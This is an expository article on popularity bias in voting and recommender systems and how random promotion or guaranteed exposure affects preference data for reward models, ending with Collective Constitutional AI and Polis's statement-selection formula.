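| Share of users who see the item | Expected votes | Weight per vote | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 60 |
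| 5% | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 199 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,414 |
| 0% | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is right on average as long as somebody sees the item, but it is very imprecise when few people do. At 0.1% exposure, one accidental vote adds 1,000 to the estimate, and the item has about a 14% chance of getting no votes at all. A dataset builder who weighted thousands of such items and kept those with the highest estimates would mostly select items whose estimates were too high by chance.

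Developers often cap the weights, which is called clipping, to make the estimates vary less. With a cap of 10, the estimate for the item at 5% exposure varies half as much, but its average also halves, to 1,000. Clipping therefore brings back some of the disadvantage the weights were meant to remove.

The weights also have to be right. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) explains that the estimate is unbiased when the estimated propensity equals the true one. If a developer thinks that 10% of users saw an item when only 5% did, the estimate will be half what it should be. For a ranked list, the developer would need to know how quickly views fall with position, which ImplicitRM and CausalRM don't provide.

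### Items that nobody saw

The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure. The standard error is zero because the estimate is always zero, whether everybody or nobody would have voted for the item. There are no votes to weight, and collecting more data under the same display rule doesn't help.

In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) study systems that choose what to show and learn from the reactions. They prove that when a developer uses past data from such a system to evaluate a new rule for choosing items, the size of the bias equals the average reward the new rule would have earned from items the old system never showed. Even infinite data would not remove this bias.

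The bias can also favour unseen items. With upvotes, a missing reaction counts as zero, the worst possible result. But Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which rewards run from −1 to 0, so zero is the best. A good rule averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad rule picks never-shown items 60% of the time, its estimated reward could also be −0.1, and training could select it.

To limit the problem of missing feedback, a developer can ban items that the old system never showed, predict their rewards from similar items, or consider only new rules that rarely pick them. In tests of all three, the last was particularly effective for learning a good rule. But banning or avoiding unseen items would preserve the concentration that a popularity feedback loop had created, so it wouldn't help a dataset builder find overlooked items.

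Prediction is more promising, and it is what reward models are for. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows that a developer doesn't need votes on every text if the judged texts include every combination of the features people care about. If people have judged short answers and complete answers, but hardly any that were both, the model has little basis for scoring one that is. A popularity feedback loop makes such gaps more likely if the items it hides have something in common, such as an unusual style.

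Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend targeted interventions while developers collect preferences, so that people also judge the rare combinations. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding* describes another option for recommender systems, asking users to rate randomly selected items. Similarly, a site that ranks by votes can promote items at random.

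## A joke website that showed unseen items at random

In 2005, Pandey and colleagues built a website of jokes and quotations to test random promotion on real people. One group of visitors saw the items ranked by votes. For the other group, the site also moved up items at random from those that nobody had viewed yet. The share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher in this second group. The researchers designed the method for search engines, and most of their evidence for it comes from simulations.

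### Building the list

The method merges two lists. The *promotion pool* holds the items that are eligible for promotion, in random order. All other items stay in a list ordered by popularity. The site then fills the page from the top:

1. The first $k-1$ places go to the $k-1$ most popular items.
2. For each later place, the site tosses a coin that lands heads with probability $r$. On heads it takes the next item from the pool, and on tails the next item from the popularity list.
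3. Once either list is empty, the other one fills the remaining places.

With $k=1$, any place can go to the pool. With $k=2$, the most popular item always stays on top.

Suppose a site has ten items. A to G have votes, in that order of popularity, and nobody has seen X, Y or Z. Without promotion, the three unseen items would be in places 8 to 10. Now set $k=2$ and $r=20\%$, and suppose the shuffle puts the pool in the order Y, Z, X. One possible series of tosses gives this list, with views calculated from the AltaVista formula:

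| Place | Coin | Item | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (protected) | A | 1,000 |
| 2 | tails | B | 354 |
| 3 | tails | C | 192 |
| 4 | heads | Y | 125 |
| 5 | tails | D | 89 |
| 6 | tails | E | 68 |
| 7 | tails | F | 54 |
| 8 | heads | Z | 44 |
| 9 | tails | G | 37 |
| 10 | none (only the pool is left) | X | 32 |

Y gets 125 views, about three times as many as it would have had at the bottom. Items below the first promoted one lose views, such as D, which drops from 125 to 89. After the next shuffle, X or Z could get Y's place.

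In this example, only unseen items can enter the pool. Pandey and colleagues call this selective promotion, and they compared it with uniform promotion, in which every item, seen or not, enters the pool with probability $r$. With $r$ at 20%, uniform promotion would put two of the ten items in the pool on average, and A would be as likely to enter as X. Only three of the ten items are unseen, so most promoted places would go to items that already have votes. In the simulations, selective promotion made good items popular much sooner and gave visitors better items on average. When $r$ is small, few items can be promoted, so it makes sense to choose ones about which nothing is known.

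### Forty-five days of jokes

The researchers collected jokes from online databases and used the ratings there to measure quality. They wanted quality to be as unequal as PageRank scores are on the web, where most pages score very low. This required many unfunny items, so they added quotations that weren't meant to be funny. Each item had its own page with three buttons, "funny", "neutral" and "not funny", and a visitor could rate it only once.

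The researchers advertised the site daily for 45 days, and 962 people took part. The site randomly assigned each newcomer to one of the two groups and used cookies to keep them there. Both groups had the same 1,000 items at any time, but each group's ranking depended only on its own members' "funny" votes. In the promotion group, all unseen items came directly after the top 20, in a random order that differed for each visitor. In the algorithm's terms, $k$ was 21 and $r$ was 1. Visitors read at the top of the page that the items were in descending order of funniness, and nobody told them about the promotion.

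No item lasted longer than 30 days. When one expired, the researchers replaced it with a new item of the same quality with no votes. They measured only the last 15 days, after all the original items had expired.

They report the result as a 60% difference and a bar chart, without vote counts. The chart's scale ends at 40%, so ranking by votes alone can have produced at most about 25% "funny" votes. They also found that visits fell with rank at almost exactly the same rate as in the AltaVista logs, so in this respect the volunteers behaved like search engine users.

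By the same formula, positions 21 and below still get about 15% of all visits to a list of 1,000 items. A good new joke could collect a few votes there, climb into the top 20 and replace a weaker joke that had been lucky early on.

### Two communities, one comparison

The researchers assigned people to groups individually, but each "funny" vote changed the list that the rest of the group saw, so the votes in a group were not independent. The experiment therefore produced only one outcome with promotion and one without, whereas Music Lab had eight separate worlds to compare.

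Brown, Hedeker and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment*, explain the problem for health trials. If everyone who receives a treatment is in a single group, researchers can't measure how much results vary between groups, so they have nothing to compare the treatment's apparent effect with. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, conclude that a trial with one hospital per treatment provides no evidence of cause and effect. That conclusion would be too harsh for the joke site, because random assignment made its two groups of visitors similar at the start, whereas the hospitals already differed before the trial. But the site's two lists could still have developed differently by chance.

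Chance could matter a lot because visits were concentrated on the top items. Under the AltaVista formula, the top item in a list of 1,000 gets 39% of the visits, and the top ten get 78%. If one very funny joke reached the top in one group but not in the other, it could noticeably change the result over 15 days.

Even small differences between groups can make a standard significance test unreliable. In a review of 23 psychology and public health studies that Brown and colleagues cite, group membership accounted for slightly more than 1% of the variation between people. Suppose it accounted for 1% on the joke site, with 481 people in each group. A test that treated everyone as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of about 2.4 and find a "significant" difference about 42% of the time even if promotion did nothing. Pandey and colleagues report no significance test. A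 difference of 60% is large and fits their model, so promotion probably helped, but the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

The site's tie-breaking rule also favoured promotion. With so few voters, many items had the same number of "funny" votes, and the site put older items first. Under ranking by votes alone, a new joke started below every old joke with no votes, near position 1,000. The formula gives an item at position 21 about 330 times as many views as one at position 1,000. Part of the 60% may come from this rule, because some new jokes would have started much higher without promotion if the site had ordered tied items randomly.

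The researchers did make one good choice by counting votes separately for each group. With shared counts, every vote a new joke gained from being promoted in one group would also have raised the joke's rank in the other group's list. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes this problem in tests of recommender systems and avoids it by splitting the items as well as the users. For example, 5% of users explore 5% of the items.

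Pandey and colleagues measured how much people liked what they saw, but did not report how unequally views or votes were distributed. On any given day, promotion may have done little to spread views more evenly, because the top place attracts about 39% of visits whichever joke is in it. Over several weeks, promotion could make views more equal if the top jokes changed more often, or less equal if the best jokes reached the top sooner and stayed there until they expired.

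### Popularity as awareness times quality

To study longer periods and larger sites, the researchers used a model in which

$$\text{popularity} = \text{awareness} \times \text{quality}$$

*Awareness* is the share of users who have visited a page at least once, and *quality* is how much an average user would like it after seeing it, from 0 to 1. A page's popularity is its awareness multiplied by its quality. A page with a quality of 0.4 that 5% of users have seen has a popularity of 0.02. A page with a quality of 0.1 that 90% have seen has a popularity of 0.09 and ranks higher despite its lower quality. Popularity determines rank, rank determines visits, and visits from new people raise awareness.

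The model comes from *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity* (Cho and Roy, 2004). They calculated that a new page would take about 60 times as long to become popular if people found pages only through a search engine that ranks by popularity as it would if they only followed links.

Pandey and colleagues judged promotion by two measures. *Time to become popular* is how long a good page takes to exceed 99% of its eventual popularity. This ignores the views that established pages lose, so they also used *quality per click*, the average quality of the pages that people visit:

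$$\text{quality per click} = \frac{\text{sum over all pages of (visits} \times \text{quality)}}{\text{total visits}}$$

Suppose a page with a quality of 0.1 is at rank 1 and gets 1,000 visits, while a page with a quality of 0.2 is at rank 2 and gets 354. The average quality per click is (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 354) / 1,354, or 0.126. Swapping the pages raises it to 0.174, the best possible value. The researchers divide the actual value by the best one, so the original order scores 0.73.

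The model simplifies by treating popularity as exactly awareness times quality, so a single visit is enough to rank a new page correctly against others that one person has seen. Real votes are much less informative. If 40% of people would find a joke funny, there is a 60% chance that its first viewer will not. Selective promotion also removes a joke from the pool after its first view, so a good joke can fall back down the list with no votes if that viewer doesn't like it. The joke site used the same rule, and promotion still seems to have worked, perhaps because enough good jokes were first shown to people who liked them.

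### Where the advice of 10% comes from

The standard simulation had 10,000 pages and 1,000 users, who together made 1,000 visits a day. The search engine could observe only 100 of these users, and popularity depended only on those 100. Pages lasted 1.5 years on average, and an unseen page of equal quality replaced each one that disappeared. The best page had a quality of 0.4.

The best pages spent most of their lives almost unknown without promotion, but known to nearly everyone with selective promotion at $k=1$ and $r=20\%$. They spent little time in between, because a page that starts to rise gets more visits at every step.

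Pandey and colleagues recommend filling 10% of positions, starting at position 1 or 2, with randomly chosen unseen pages. This gave most of the benefit in the simulations, and they thought users would hardly notice one untested page in ten. Starting at position 2 is useful when people expect a particular result on top, such as a university's home page when they search for its name. Established pages move down only slightly. When the random placement starts at position 1 ($k=1$), a page that would rank ninth moves down one place on average.

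They also tried starting further down and found that this required more randomness. The rank formula shows why, because most visits go to the first few places. The table gives the pool's share of visits to a list of 10,000 pages for the starting positions they tested, assuming that the pool doesn't run out:

| First place open to the pool | Pool's share of visits with $r=10\%$ | $r$ needed to give the pool 10% of visits |
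|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 16% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 31% |
| 11 | 2.3% | 43% |
| 21 | 1.6% | 61% |

The live test did not use the recommended settings. It placed all unseen items starting at position 21, so its results support promoting unseen items in general but not the 10% figure.

The right amount of randomness also depends on how quickly new items arrive. In the standard simulation, about 18 new pages appear each day. With 10% randomness starting at position 1, the pool gets about 10 visits a day from users the search engine can observe, so at least 45% of new pages disappear before any of these users sees them. The problem is smaller for a voting site that counts everyone's votes, because all 100 of the pool's daily visits would count. The arrival rate also helps explain why promotion worked better in simulations with longer-lived pages, where fewer new pages compete for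 the same places.

### When promotion helps little

Promotion is unnecessary if people already see every item often. In the simulations, this happened when an average page got about 1,000 visits a day. The rank formula then gives even the last of 10,000 pages about four visits a day, so people soon discover it if it is good. In the standard simulation, where the whole community makes only 1,000 visits a day, the last page would get a visit only about once every seven years, which is far longer than it exists. Promotion helped substantially when total visits were between about 100 and 10,000 a day.

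The benefit also depends on new items being worth trying. In the model, a new page is on average as good as the one it replaces. On a site where most submissions are spam, giving new items 10% of the places would show visitors more poor items than it does in the model.

The model probably exaggerates the problem for search engines, because it assumes that everyone interested in a topic gets the same list of pages, whatever they search for. *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006) compared the traffic of 28,164 websites with the number of links pointing to them. If all searches returned one shared list, a site with twice as many links should get about 3.5 times as much traffic, but in the data it got less than twice as much. They attribute this to the variety of searches, because an obscure page can come first for a specific query that few other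 pages match.

Cho and Roy found that over seven months, the 20% of pages that already had the most links gained more than 70% of new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none. These figures don't show how much search engines contributed, or how much the popular pages deserved their links. The evidence from Fortunato and colleagues is a good reason to doubt the factor of 60 for search engines, but it is a weaker objection for a discussion site, where many visitors see the same front page.

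### Using promotion to choose training data

Pandey and colleagues did not train a model on the votes. Their advice could improve training data only if the site that collects the votes promoted items itself. The site would also have to accept a loss that is easier to see than the gain. When Airbnb moved new listings up its search results, it could accurately measure the short-term loss of relevance but found the long-term gain hard to quantify, according to *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (2020).

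Each promoted item would need more than one view. Even after 50 views, the standard error of the like rate is almost 6 percentage points for an item that 20% of people like. The image-sharing service Pinterest, which has tested promotion at a much larger scale, keeps an item in its exploration pool until it has enough positive reactions or until even an optimistic estimate of its appeal is low (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *PinEqualizer*). This rule would keep a good joke from being dropped after one unlucky view.

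Showing each item more times requires more traffic. A site that receives 1,000 posts a day and wants 50 views of each needs 50,000 promoted views a day. If 10% of all views go to the pool, the site needs 500,000 views a day in total. Pinterest receives far too many images to try them all, so it selects the most promising ones using a model's predictions and any reactions so far. This wastes fewer views than random selection, but if the model wrongly rates unusual items low, they could keep missing out on the views that might correct it. A builder who wants to find overlooked kinds of text should reserve some places for items chosen at random.

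The position of the promoted items matters too. *Evaluation of Explore-Exploit Policies in Multi-result Ranking Systems* (2015) describes a cautious method that changes only the last suggestion on the screen and chooses among candidates that narrowly missed being shown. The resulting data can help train a better ranking model. But items far down the ranking are still never shown, so the method wouldn't help a builder find them.

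Voters would also have to judge promoted items by their content. Pandey and colleagues' model includes position bias but no herding, and visitors might take zero votes as a bad sign. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and Mladenov, 2023) shows that when popularity influences what people choose, their choices may not be enough to work out an item's quality. Hiding the vote counts of promoted items would reduce this problem.

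Even with promotion, total votes would remain a poor measure of quality. Once an item leaves the pool, the site ranks it by popularity again, and a lead it gained by early luck can grow. Votes per view from the item's time in the pool would be a better measure. The site sets the odds, so it can calculate each item's probability of appearing in each place, which outsiders normally have to guess. To make preference pairs, a builder could compare two items that were in the pool under the same conditions.

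These votes would still measure only what people like. That is enough for jokes, which are meant to amuse readers, but not for everything people vote on. For example, giving every GitHub repository equal exposure would not necessarily make stars a better guide to useful training code.

The best amount of randomness for visitors may be too low for a dataset. Pandey and colleagues chose the 10% figure with quality per click and the experience of search users in mind, so it maximises neither the accuracy of the votes nor the number of items with reliable scores. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) analyses a model in which each user looks at a few items and picks the best one. If users see random items, popularity eventually matches quality even when they compare only two at a time, but the average quality of their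 picks is low. That result might suit a dataset builder, but not a site that wants its visitors to come back. One solution is to pay a separate group of people to judge random items, so that ordinary visitors don't have to read them.

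## Guaranteed exposure in recommender systems

Random promotion gives unseen items a chance, but an unlucky one can still get almost no views. A platform can instead promote each item until it reaches a minimum number of views. Blahut and Koupil (2024), in *Bypassing the Popularity Bias*, tested this at Seznam.cz, a Czech platform that recommends articles, videos and podcasts to millions of people a day. They wanted specialist publishers to earn enough from advertising to stay on the platform, so they based the minimum on advertising revenue and click rates, not on how many views it takes to judge an item.

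### Finding readers for an article

The platform's recommender represents every reader and every item as a list of 128 numbers. A reader's list is the average of the lists for items in their recent history, and the recommender compares it with an item's list to get a match score. Normally the recommender starts with a reader and searches for the items that match best. Blahut and Koupil reversed the search, so it starts with an item from a selected publisher and looks for the readers who match best.

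When a reader is a good match for several promoted items, sorting them by score favours items that score well with everybody. Suppose a reader scores 0.9 for a cookery article, but 5,000 other readers score higher. The same reader scores 0.6 for a beekeeping article, and only two others score higher. Sorting by score puts the cookery article first, but sorting by the reader's rank among all readers for each article puts the beekeeping article first, because the reader is its third-best match.

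The system repeated the search every hour and put up to three promoted items in each batch of 20 recommendations. It stopped promoting an item once it reached the minimum. The recommender learns each item's list of numbers from clicks, so new items have no useful list, and the platform first had to show them to people at random.

In a live test, Blahut and Koupil randomly assigned users to the ordinary recommender, to promotion with randomly chosen readers, or to one of three versions of matched promotion. In the table, the two exposure columns give the change from the ordinary recommender, and the last column compares click rates on promoted items with those of random readers:

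| Readers and order of promoted items | Exposure share of the least-seen half of all items | Selected items reaching the minimum | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random readers | +9.2% | +181% | baseline |
| Matched readers, random order | +9.0% | +43% | +271% |
| Matched readers, by score | +9.9% | +41% | +261% |
| Matched readers, by reader's rank | +33.3% | +45% | +300% |

Showing items to random readers brought far more items to the minimum exposure, but matched readers were up to four times as likely to click. Sorting by the reader's rank did best overall. It also reduced the exposure share of the most popular 1% of items by 1.6%, but the average click rate across all recommendations fell by 1.04% and clicks per user fell by 1.67%.

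These are relative changes, and Blahut and Koupil don't give the starting shares or margins of error. If the least-seen half of items had 3% of all exposure, a rise of a third would bring it to 4%. One matched version raised this share by 33% and the other two by about 10%, which is odd because all three choose readers in the same way and differ only in the order of the items.

They then made the rank version standard. Over the following months, the share of selected items reaching the minimum rose to about the level reached with random readers in the test. Promotion supplied about 40% of the minimum, and the main recommender supplied the rest. Blahut and Koupil suggest that promotion "kick-starts" an item, which is plausible, but they don't report how many views the main recommender would have given these items without promotion.

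### Does the main recommender change?

The main recommender retrained every five minutes, partly on people's responses to promoted items. It recommended 18% more distinct items in the groups with matched promotion than in the group without promotion. This count excludes the promoted slots, so the result is rare evidence that changing exposure can change what a trained model does.

Blahut and Koupil attribute the increase to the new training data, but they don't say whether each group had its own copy of the model. If all groups shared one model, retraining would have changed the recommendations for everyone, including the group without promotion. The difference between groups would then have to come from something else, such as people's reading histories. Clicking on a beekeeping article changes a reader's list of numbers, so even an unchanged model would then recommend different things to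 that reader. With a shared model, the 18% would also leave out any benefit of retraining that all groups received.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* describes an experiment by Google researchers on a short-video platform. They gave one group of users ordinary recommendations. For another group, they randomly varied the ranking scores, with larger changes for videos about which the model was less certain. They then trained a separate model on each group's data and tested each one in the same ordinary recommender. The model trained on the second group's more varied data made more certain predictions and led to higher user satisfaction, and its advantage grew over three months.

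This is much better evidence that exposure affects a model through its training data. But the researchers did not guarantee any video a minimum number of views, and they did not report whether the second model spread exposure more evenly. Someone could combine the strengths of the two studies by training separate models on data with and without guaranteed exposure, then counting how often each model recommends each item.

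A very small change in exposure may alter later recommendations. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a 2022 campaign on a large Chinese video platform that promoted short clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. Each user in the treatment group got at most one boosted clip, and only 18% of the group saw any of the clips, compared with 2% of the control group. Yet the treatment group used the app 15% more between 1 and 5 a.m. that week. Over the next eight weeks, the share of game videos in its recommendations was about 4% higher than in the control group's, and the share of book videos was 2% lower.

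Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender learned from people's reactions to the clips. Their results fit that explanation, but people who stay up later may also watch different things, which would change their recommendations even if the clips had no special effect on the model. The effect is also surprisingly large, since it implies that seeing a clip because of the boost raised a person's late-night use by 93%.

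### Removing position bias at Zalando

A platform can also spread exposure by correcting its ranking model, without reserving places. At Zalando, Dzhoha and colleagues gave the model each product's position during training to separate the effect of position from relevance. When the model ranked products for customers, they set the position to the same default value for every product.

They used a penalty to limit how much the model could attribute to position. Tests on past data show what happened as they relaxed it:

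| Penalty | Popularity of the top six products | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −4.3% | +0.2% |
| 0.0001 | −8.7% | −1.4% |
| 0.00001 | −14.7% | −2.7% |

With the strongest penalty, the change in relevance was indistinguishable from zero. A stronger correction for position made the top products less popular but also less relevant. The live test used the mildest version, which helps explain why sales and engagement did not fall.

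It also explains why the effect on concentration was modest. The number of products that make up the top tenth of interactions rose by 3.1%, and the number that make up 90% rose by only 0.5%. By another measure, popularity was 2.5% less skewed after the launch, although Dzhoha and colleagues say that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous. Unlike the method at Seznam.cz, the correction did no detectable harm, but it doesn't guarantee any product a view.

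### When shuffling makes exposure less equal

Shuffling every list can make exposure less equal. In most large recommenders, a fast first stage picks a few candidates for each user, and a slower second stage ranks them. Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Random Isn't Always Fair* that if some items are candidates far more often than others, shuffling the second stage gives those items more exposure.

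They give an example with ten users and ten items, A to J. Each user gets four candidates and looks only at the first. Item J is on everyone's list, perhaps because the system uses it to fill short lists, but it usually ranks last. Every item is the best match for exactly one user, so sorting by relevance gives each item one view. If the system shuffles the lists, J has a one in four chance of coming first for each of the ten users and gets 2.5 views on average:

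| Item | Lists it is on | Views, sorted by relevance | Average views, shuffled | Average views, shuffled with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4 each | 1 each | 1 each | about 1.1 each |
| D to I | 3 each | 1 each | 0.75 each | 0.91 to 0.99 each |
| J | 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.01 |

Shuffling raises the Gini coefficient from 0 to about 0.20. The last column shows the effect of the remedy that Bower and colleagues propose, which brings the coefficient down to 0.04. It gives each candidate a weight of

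$$\alpha e^{\beta r} + \frac{1}{W + \alpha}$$

where $r$ is the item's relevance to the user and $W$ is the number of lists it is on. An item's chance of taking first place is its weight divided by the total weight of the list, and the system fills the remaining places in the same way. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, as in the table, only the second term matters, so J has a weight of 1/10 and A has a weight of 1/4. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both large, the system almost always sorts by relevance.

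In a simulation with 1,000 items, Bower and colleagues made ten items less relevant but far more likely to be candidates. With plain shuffling, the most-viewed 1% of items received more than 20% of views. An existing method that mixes relevance with chance reduced this share to 6% at best, and the new weights reduced it to 2%. Bower and colleagues worked at Twitter and write that they had seen shuffling increase inequality in practice, but they report no data from the platform.

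The paradox occurs only when frequent candidates usually rank low. If J had been first on every list, sorting by relevance would have given it all ten views, and shuffling would have reduced that to 2.5. The weights also can't help an item that the first stage never picks. Seznam.cz avoided this problem by starting with the item and drawing random readers for it, so being on few lists didn't matter.

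### New items on large platforms

At Pinterest, Gudmundsson and colleagues compared the share of new images entering and leaving the candidate selection and ranking stages. In related-image suggestions, many new images reached the ranking stage, but most ended up too low for anyone to see. In search, new images dropped out earlier, during candidate selection.

Pinterest made changes at every stage. For example, it randomly hid images' past engagement counts from the ranking model during training so the model would rely more on what was in the image. It also gave images with few views a scoring bonus that shrinks as views accumulate. From 2024, these and other changes raised views of new content by 350%. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of content providers with more than a set share of engagement rose by 99%. This suggests success became less concentrated, though other factors could have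 caused some of the increase.

Other platforms report similar shifts. In a seven-day test on a video platform, *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026) changed how the first stage finds candidates. Views of videos with fewer than 5,000 past views rose by 279%, while views of those with at least 100,000 fell by only 2%. The gap is so large because the little-seen videos started from a low base. *SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025) raised the distribution of new videos at Meta by 36% without lowering their engagement rate. It first shows a video to the creator's social connections. Friends may like a video because of who made it, so their likes would be poor training labels, even though showing it to them first is a sensible way to find an audience.

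The Google researchers also reserved places for new and little-seen videos. They counted only the reactions a video received after it left those places and had to compete normally. The number of videos that got more than 1,000 positive reactions within a week rose by 58.5%, and over three months the number passing 10 million rose by about 54%. Many videos that few people had seen were evidently good enough to succeed.

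These numbers come from a test that split the videos as well as the users between two groups. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a split at Snap. With no other change, viewers who could see videos from only 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on new content than viewers who could see 70%. This may be one reason many tests, including the one at Seznam.cz, randomise only users.

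### What a fair trial costs

None of these platforms set out to measure how much people like each item, which is what someone who builds a dataset needs to know. The cost of that is easy to estimate. Suppose the builder wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two items, and a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. If the true approval rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each item needs about

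$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

views. For rates of 20% and 10%, this is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 views for each item. A thousand new items would need 200,000. If trials fill three places in every 20, the platform needs 1.3 million views in total.

| Approval rates to tell apart | Views per item | Views for 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 60 | 60,000 |
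| 20% and 10% | 200 | 200,000 |
| 20% and 15% | 900 | 900,000 |
| 20% and 18% | 6,000 | 6 million |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 2.3 million |

The last row matters because only a few percent of viewers vote on many sites. Small differences in quality take so many views to detect that a builder should usually leave pairs of similar items unlabelled.

Many items get far fewer than 200 views. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median reader comment on a Korean webcomic platform got 12 views in a week, so it would take about 17 weeks to reach 200. To reduce the number of views needed, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict how many people would click on each comment, and gave the prediction the same weight as 40 views. After 12 real views, the prediction still accounts for 77% of the weight in a comment's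 estimated click rate. These estimates can help a platform choose what to show, but a dataset built from them would mostly reflect GPT-4.1's predictions.

Two hundred views per item may be more than a builder needs. After 50 views each, an item with 20% approval is ahead of one with 10% approval about 90% of the time. A reward model can learn from labels that are 90% accurate, so it may be better to try four times as many items with 50 views each. If the builder only wants to know whether an item beats a known rate of 10%, about 86 views are enough to detect a true rate of 20%.

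### Stopping early on weak items

The platform can also stop a trial once an item is clearly weak, as Pinterest does. A simple version is to check every item after 50 views and drop those with five votes or fewer. (With five votes, the one-sided 95% upper limit on approval is just under 20%.) Suppose 100 of the 1,000 new items have 20% approval, 400 have 10% and 500 have 5%, and items that pass continue to 200 views:

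| True approval | Items | Items that continue | Views without early stopping | Views with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 95 | 20,000 | 19,300 |
| 10% | 400 | 154 | 80,000 | 43,000 |
| 5% | 500 | 19 | 100,000 | 27,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 268 | 200,000 | about 90,000 |

Early stopping saves more than half the views and loses about five of the 100 best items. It would lose more if the platform checked after every view, because each check is another chance to drop a good item during an unlucky run.

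The check also biases the scores. Items with a true approval of 10% that fail it have an average measured approval of 7.3%, because the items that fail tend to be those that got fewer approvals by chance. Comparisons between dropped and surviving items should use only the first 50 views of each.

In *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) go further at Google by predicting how many views each new item needs before the main recommender will start recommending it. Items that seem unlikely to reach that point receive fewer views, in proportion to how well people respond to them. This suits a platform that wants more items to recommend, but it is less suitable for preference data because a preference pair also needs a reliable score for the losing item.

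The pass mark may also affect what people submit. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) argues that creators have little reason to improve if a trial is too easy or too hard to pass. With a pass mark of six votes in 50 views, raising approval from 10% to 20% increases the chance of passing from 38% to 95%. With a pass mark of one vote, an item with 10% approval already passes more than 99% of the time.

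### Who bears the cost

Guaranteed exposure shows users some poor items, and they haven't agreed to evaluate them. If the trial items in the example replace items with 20% approval, users cast 23,000 fewer approval votes over the 200,000 views. With early stopping, the loss falls to about 8,500. Spread over a million daily visitors, 200,000 views is one trial item per person every five days, which most people would hardly notice, but the same trial could ruin the front page of a small site.

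The objection is stronger against a permanent minimum of exposure than against a trial. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an example in which guaranteeing every creator some exposure keeps a niche creator on the platform, but also forces people to see a second creator's work, which has little value for any of them. A trial with a stopping rule would show the second creator's work briefly and then drop it.

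Guaranteed exposure may benefit users. Pinterest compared people who could see new content with people who could see only older content, after removing an equal amount of content at random from the first group. In 2025, the first group had 18.5% more shopping sessions. But this difference reflects the effect of all new content, including items that would have done well without guaranteed exposure, so it doesn't show that the benefits of the extra exposure outweighed its drawbacks. If the votes go into a training dataset, much of the benefit may go to users of another product.

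Matching items with suitable readers makes a trial more pleasant for them, but it changes what the votes measure. At Seznam.cz, the best-matched readers clicked on the same set of items at four times the rate of random readers. A beekeeping article shown only to beekeepers could therefore outscore a better article shown to a general audience. To make a fair preference pair, the platform would have to show both articles to similar groups of readers, even if some of them aren't interested in the topic.

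## A public vote on principles for a language model

A developer who runs the vote can control exposure from the start instead of repairing someone else's data. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did this in 2023, when they asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the winning rules. They used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for steering a model with a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic's employees had put together the company's existing list.

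*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. The paper gives an average of 34, which seems to be the number of votes per statement. The researchers tried to match the sample to US adults in age, gender, income and region, but they admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot tests without this filter attracted a lot of spam. The voters therefore probably knew more about AI than the average American.

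### How Polis chooses the next statement

The project collected votes with Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations. It shows one statement at a time, and the participant chooses agree, disagree or pass. Since there is no list, no statement can benefit from being at the top of one. Polis picks the next statement at random, but earlier votes affect the odds. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give each statement this priority:

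$$\text{priority} = \left[P_a\,(1-P_p)\,(1+E)\,\left(1+2^{\,3-N/5}\right)\right]^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of votes the statement has received, $P_a$ is the estimated chance that a person agrees with it, and $P_p$ is the estimated chance that they pass. The extremity $E$ is larger for statements that help separate people into opinion groups. Polis estimates $P_a$ as the number of agree votes plus 1, divided by $N + 2$, and estimates $P_p$ the same way from pass votes, so both start at one half. A statement's chance of appearing next is its priority divided by the total priority of all statements the participant can still vote on.

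The last factor favours new statements. It starts at 9 and approaches 1 as votes arrive. The table shows its effect on two statements that nobody passes on, with an extremity of 0:

| Votes so far | Newness factor | Priority if 80% agree | Priority if 40% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.37 | 3.37 |
| 10 | 3 | 4.25 | 1.31 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
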